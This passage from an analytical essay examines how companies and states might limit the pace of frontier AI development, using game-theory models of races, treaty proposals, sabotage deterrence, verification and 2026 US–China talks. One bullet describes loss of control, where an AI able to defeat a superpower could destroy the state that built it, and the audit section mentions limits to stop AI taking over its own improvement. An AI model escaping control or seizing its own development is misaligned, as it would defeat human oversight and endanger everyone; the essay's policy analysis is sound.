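**Audits and disclosure** do not limit speed, but no limit would work well without them. Rivals need to know that a company is complying, but the company does not want to reveal its methods. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial solution. Anthropic could remove confidential evidence, but METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on evidence it had to leave out. An evaluator could similarly confirm that a company was below a limit without publishing how it trained its AI. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, which is harder if the company chose it.

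The legality of common limits is still uncertain. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Gan reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring sees possible antitrust concerns even in the accord's regular meetings on safety standards. Pachocki's proposal is legally safer than a contract to slow down, because a company can usually adopt a limit by itself. But the competitive problem remains, because a company can abandon such a limit much more easily than it can break a contract.

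A law would deal with both problems by binding every company without an agreement between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed one on November 30 with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps.

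US legislation had largely stalled by then. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might still resist. Such a law could bind every lab in the United States but not foreign labs, which Gan's model leaves out.

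## Races and agreements between states

A limit that also covered Chinese labs would need an agreement between governments, and no higher authority could make them keep it. Unlike companies, governments can also offer technology to a rival if it holds back, or attack its data centers if it doesn't.

### When a moratorium pays

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states either race toward superintelligence or accept a moratorium and pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs both states C, compared with a safe win worth 1. The earlier example left out luck and differences in ability. In the full model, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

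1/(1 + exp(−d/σ))

A state's score is its capability, plus 0.15 if it races. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but a state always wins under this formula, so σ measures luck instead.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. If C is 5, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The table gives one state's payoff in each case.

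| Cost of catastrophe C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, the game is an assurance game, and a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to pause too. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races, because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of finishing first and preventing the danger. The game changes from one type to the next at C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

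A gap in capability moves these lines. The next table shows which outcomes are stable at each value of C.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

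A strong leader will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks, while the laggard has more to gain from racing. In the last row, racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. But once C is above 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause too, and the states no longer need to trust each other.

A smaller winner's advantage or more luck also helps. With equal states, cutting W to 0.7 lowers the two dividing lines to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

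The outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived severity is rising, citing polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government's C is above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

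The word "moratorium" is also misleading, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, though it does so safely. Under a real ban, a state that stopped would have no chance of winning, and stopping alone would not reduce the risk. Racing would therefore be the best response to a racing rival, however large C was. Two states could still keep to a ban together if C were large enough.

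### When one country's caution is useless

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

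When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating therefore brings a gain of

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and costs c. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2. When c is less than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is more, they are in an assurance game.

In RAND's model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, because it would incur c anyway. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful state can remove the danger by winning. This is realistic only if the loser then stops or the winner can stop it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, in which case RAND's assumption is closer to the truth.

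Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because these earnings then matter more. If the countries choose one pace permanently, this conclusion follows from their formula only when the gain from accelerating is larger than c. When c is larger, the prospect of AGI itself discourages acceleration, and this effect is weaker when AGI is further away.

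Countries can also punish cheating, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, by accelerating permanently once they discover it. Leaving aside earnings from ordinary AI, the agreement holds if

chance that AGI arrives before discovery < c ÷ gain from accelerating

With a gain of 1.2 and c of 1, that chance can be as high as 83%. So an agreement can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if cheating is detected soon enough.

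### The argument that treaties will fail

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that arms control for superintelligence would be unstable. He thinks a country could easily break out of an agreement and that a rival only months behind might never catch up. Under RAND's formula, these two conditions together strengthen the incentive to cheat. An easy breakout raises the chance that the cheater finishes before anyone notices, and a permanent lead makes A − B larger, which raises the gain from cheating.

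Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year, and the same chance in every later year. In the example above, inspectors would have about 31 months to discover cheating. If the difference between winning and losing were three times as large, they would have less than six months. With these larger stakes, if AGI had an even chance of arriving within three months instead of a year, they would have about six weeks.

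Aschenbrenner is therefore right that an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. But the danger depends on how long a lead lasts, and the evidence suggests that small leads usually fade unless AI progress speeds up further progress. An agreement that eventually collapsed could still be useful if researchers made AI safer in the meantime. His argument is strongest against a treaty that countries sign at the last moment and cannot verify.

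### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They discuss superintelligence because the case for a decisive advantage is clearest there. They grant the assumptions of a race's supporters that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

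A race would then create three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it. A decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in ability, which is when control would probably be hardest. Competition would leave less time to prepare.
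- **Concentrated power.** The people in charge of the AI would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad. Working quickly and in secret would leave the public no say, so a democracy might win the race and lose its democracy.

A state has to get past all three dangers to win. If each had a 20% chance of ruining the project, the state would succeed only 51% of the time.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race might avoid provoking an attack. Rivals might not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be close and victory uncertain. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, and would race only if they expected others to.

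This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be an overwhelming weapon. It is weaker against people who want an economic lead. It also does not remove Aschenbrenner's worry, since a state in an assurance game still races if it doubts its rival's promise. The game is an assurance game only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and a government that thought its own project was safe and well defended might think racing alone was better.

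Both sides may also overestimate what AGI could do as a weapon. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it would let any country disarm a nuclear rival. If he is right, and the same holds for superintelligence, a state has less reason to race and its rivals have less reason to attack it.

### Sharing technology in return for limits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is one model for restraint. Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to work toward disarmament. In a similar agreement on AI, the leading country might share medical discoveries, safety methods or access to its models with countries that accepted limits on their own development.

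The leader might benefit from such a deal because a desperate laggard endangers it too. In the earlier example from Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard expects a payoff of −0.60 if it waits and −0.47 if it deploys a dangerous AI. It would therefore wait in exchange for shared technology worth more than 0.13 to it. If the laggard deployed, the leader would have a 29% chance of losing and an 11% chance of suffering a disaster. With the same enmity of 0.6, these risks lower the leader's expected payoff by 0.28. Both countries gain from any deal that raises the laggard's payoff by more than 0.13 and lowers the leader's by less than 0.28.

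However, the shared technology must not help the laggard race. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI is even harder to divide into peaceful and dangerous parts, because a model that designs medicines may also speed up AI research. Giving the laggard access that the leader can withdraw is safer than handing over the model, since the laggard then has a continuing reason to comply. But the laggard would have to trust the leader not to withdraw access once the laggard had given up its own project.

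The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly a bargain between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. China already has strong AI developers, so in an AI agreement it would probably want limits on American companies too. The treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### The threat of sabotage

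Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that requires much less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state that aggressively tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Rivals could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centers. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI.

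Katzke and Futerman fear a pre-emptive attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues, who think rivals can already threaten one, rely on that threat to keep the peace. To reduce the risk of a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centers away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

The more a state values winning, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose a project costs 1 and, if nobody interferes, has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 10. Sabotage deters the state only if rivals can stop the project more than 83% of the time. If the prize is worth 100, they must be able to stop it more than 98% of the time. A state that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would therefore be very hard to deter, unless it also feared retaliation after a failed attempt.

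The rival must also attack at the right time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually inside companies that also serve ordinary customers. The rival could strike too early and start a conflict over commercial research, or wait too long and fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms would make the targets smaller. States that feared sabotage could also hide their data centers or hurry to finish, which would make an agreement harder to check.

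Countries that threaten sabotage might carry it out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperation produces the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. To change that result, deterrence would have to make each country hold back as long as the other did. Each would need to know what the other was doing, so even deterrence requires something like verification.

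### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors must catch a country that cheats and let an honest country prove that it is complying. This proof matters because every country in RAND's models wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival is doing so.

| Way of cheating | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building a secret data center | Chip purchases, electricity use, satellite images | Many small sites are harder to find than one large one |
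| Training secretly in a declared data center | Power use and computer records | Ordinary work can disguise training |
| Finding better training methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, records of experiments | Research can advance without a large training run |
| Using AI to automate AI research | Records of how a lab uses its own models | It can look like ordinary programming |
| Stealing a rival's model | Security records and later similarities | The thief avoids the training that inspectors look for |

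The first two are the easiest to detect, but inspectors could still miss them. Power meters work only in data centers that inspectors know about, and some of the roughly 4.5 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner could be in a secret one.

An agreement that counted only chips would have the same weakness as a domestic compute cap, because it would not limit better algorithms, which would be the hardest kind of progress to control. Inspectors could watch researchers more closely instead, but governments would worry that the inspectors were spies. A rival could also use a list of data centers to choose targets for an attack.

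Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. They argue that verification has worked in such conditions before. Their description might fit a secret military project, but in 2026 the leading developers are companies that sell general-purpose models. These companies can switch the same data center between serving customers and training a more powerful model.

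### The United States and China in late 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

The two presidents met again in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree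 to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs.

If AI agents from an American company attacked Chinese computers on their own, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation through an incident channel could stop China from retaliating, provided that China believed it. The channel does not require either country to slow down. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the US lead, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

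At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States would not allow anything to control or stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi met Trump that day and called for their countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area where the countries should cooperate more, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

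The most specific result concerns weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not this agreement. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a software update could let a weapon act without a person's approval. Even if both countries kept it, it would not slow the race to AGI.

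The United States is restricting technology rather than sharing it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved. Bessent called the US lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause, but it helps only if the leader uses it to pause.

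Trump's remarks fit a government that thinks a catastrophe would do little harm, and in both state-level models such a government races. Xi's call for coordination fits an assurance game better, but it is weak evidence of what China would do. A common limit would hold back the Americans first because they are ahead, so China could favor one even if it would cheat later. If either country invited inspectors into its own data centers, that would be stronger evidence that it would cooperate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.
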